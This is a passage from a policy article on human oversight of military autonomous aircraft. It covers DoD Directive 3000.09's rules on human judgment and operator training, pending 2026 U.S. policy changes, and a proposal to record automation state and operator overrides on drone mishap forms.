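Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for these aircraft. Search has reviewed them and writes that there is still no guidance on how to tell whether an aircraft's unexpected behavior is smart or a malfunction. Search also argues that commanders should not simply order units to use the aircraft. Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, put more weight on leadership, saying that strong support from the top was needed to overcome "cultural barriers", according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits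 more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft*. Leaders can order crews to fly with an autonomous wingman, but crews need evidence of its reliability to judge how far to trust it.

### What American policy requires

The Air Force began testing weapons integration on Collaborative Combat Aircraft in February 2026, according to the Air Force Safety Center. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers armed versions but excludes unarmed platforms, so an unarmed surveillance drone could have a confusing landing display without breaching the directive.

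The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to control each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

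Its rules on displays and training are more specific. Trained operators must be able to understand which actions are theirs and which are the system's, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained and regularly review whether they understand the system's limits in realistic conditions. These rules would address several of the problems in the Watchkeeper and Patriot cases, but they do not cover when an operator should override a landing or how to judge a surprising turn.

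Most new autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but Congress must be told. Some human-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from the review. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt, although its operators' mistakes show that training still matters.

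These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

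Congress was also considering its own rules. In June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that emphasised human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But a congressional watchdog found in an October report that military AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

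### What mishap forms should record

The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That would help, but a rule limited to weapons would miss unarmed drones, and a count of incidents would not show whether an operator had overridden working automation. Four additional entries on every drone mishap form would make that question much easier to answer:

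| Entry | What investigators should record | Example: WK050 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation state | Mode, current action, and whether the action and its data were correct | Correct automatic go-around after a missed touchdown |
| Override | Command, time, height, and whether the operator could undo it; or "none" | Engine cut at 40 feet, with no time to undo it |
| Stated reason | The operator's explanation, and whether recordings support it | Not published |
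| Likely outcome without the override | Best estimate, confidence and method | Aircraft would have completed its go-around |

Investigators should fill in the form even when nobody overrode the automation. For K-MAX, they would record that the automation was failing, that the crew intervened late, and that intervening earlier would probably have saved the helicopter. Otherwise the database would include harmful overrides but omit cases where crews waited too long to intervene.

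Investigators should ask why the operator overrode the automation before showing them the flight data, because people can easily change their memories to fit what they learn later. When investigators record the reason, "unknown" must be a separate choice from "no distrust". American safety boards could use their promise of confidentiality to get a candid answer.

Investigators will often be unsure whether the aircraft would have survived. They might be able to tell from the log in the case of an automatic abort, but might need hundreds of simulated flights if a gust or a failing sensor was involved. If the aircraft survives in 70 per cent of the simulations, they should record that figure rather than "yes" or "no".

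Armed forces need the same information from flights that end safely. In 2012 the Defense Science Board recommended a shared system for operators in every service to report how autonomous systems behaved in training and on missions. Ground stations could fill in the mode, time and command automatically, and the operator could add a sentence about why they intervened.
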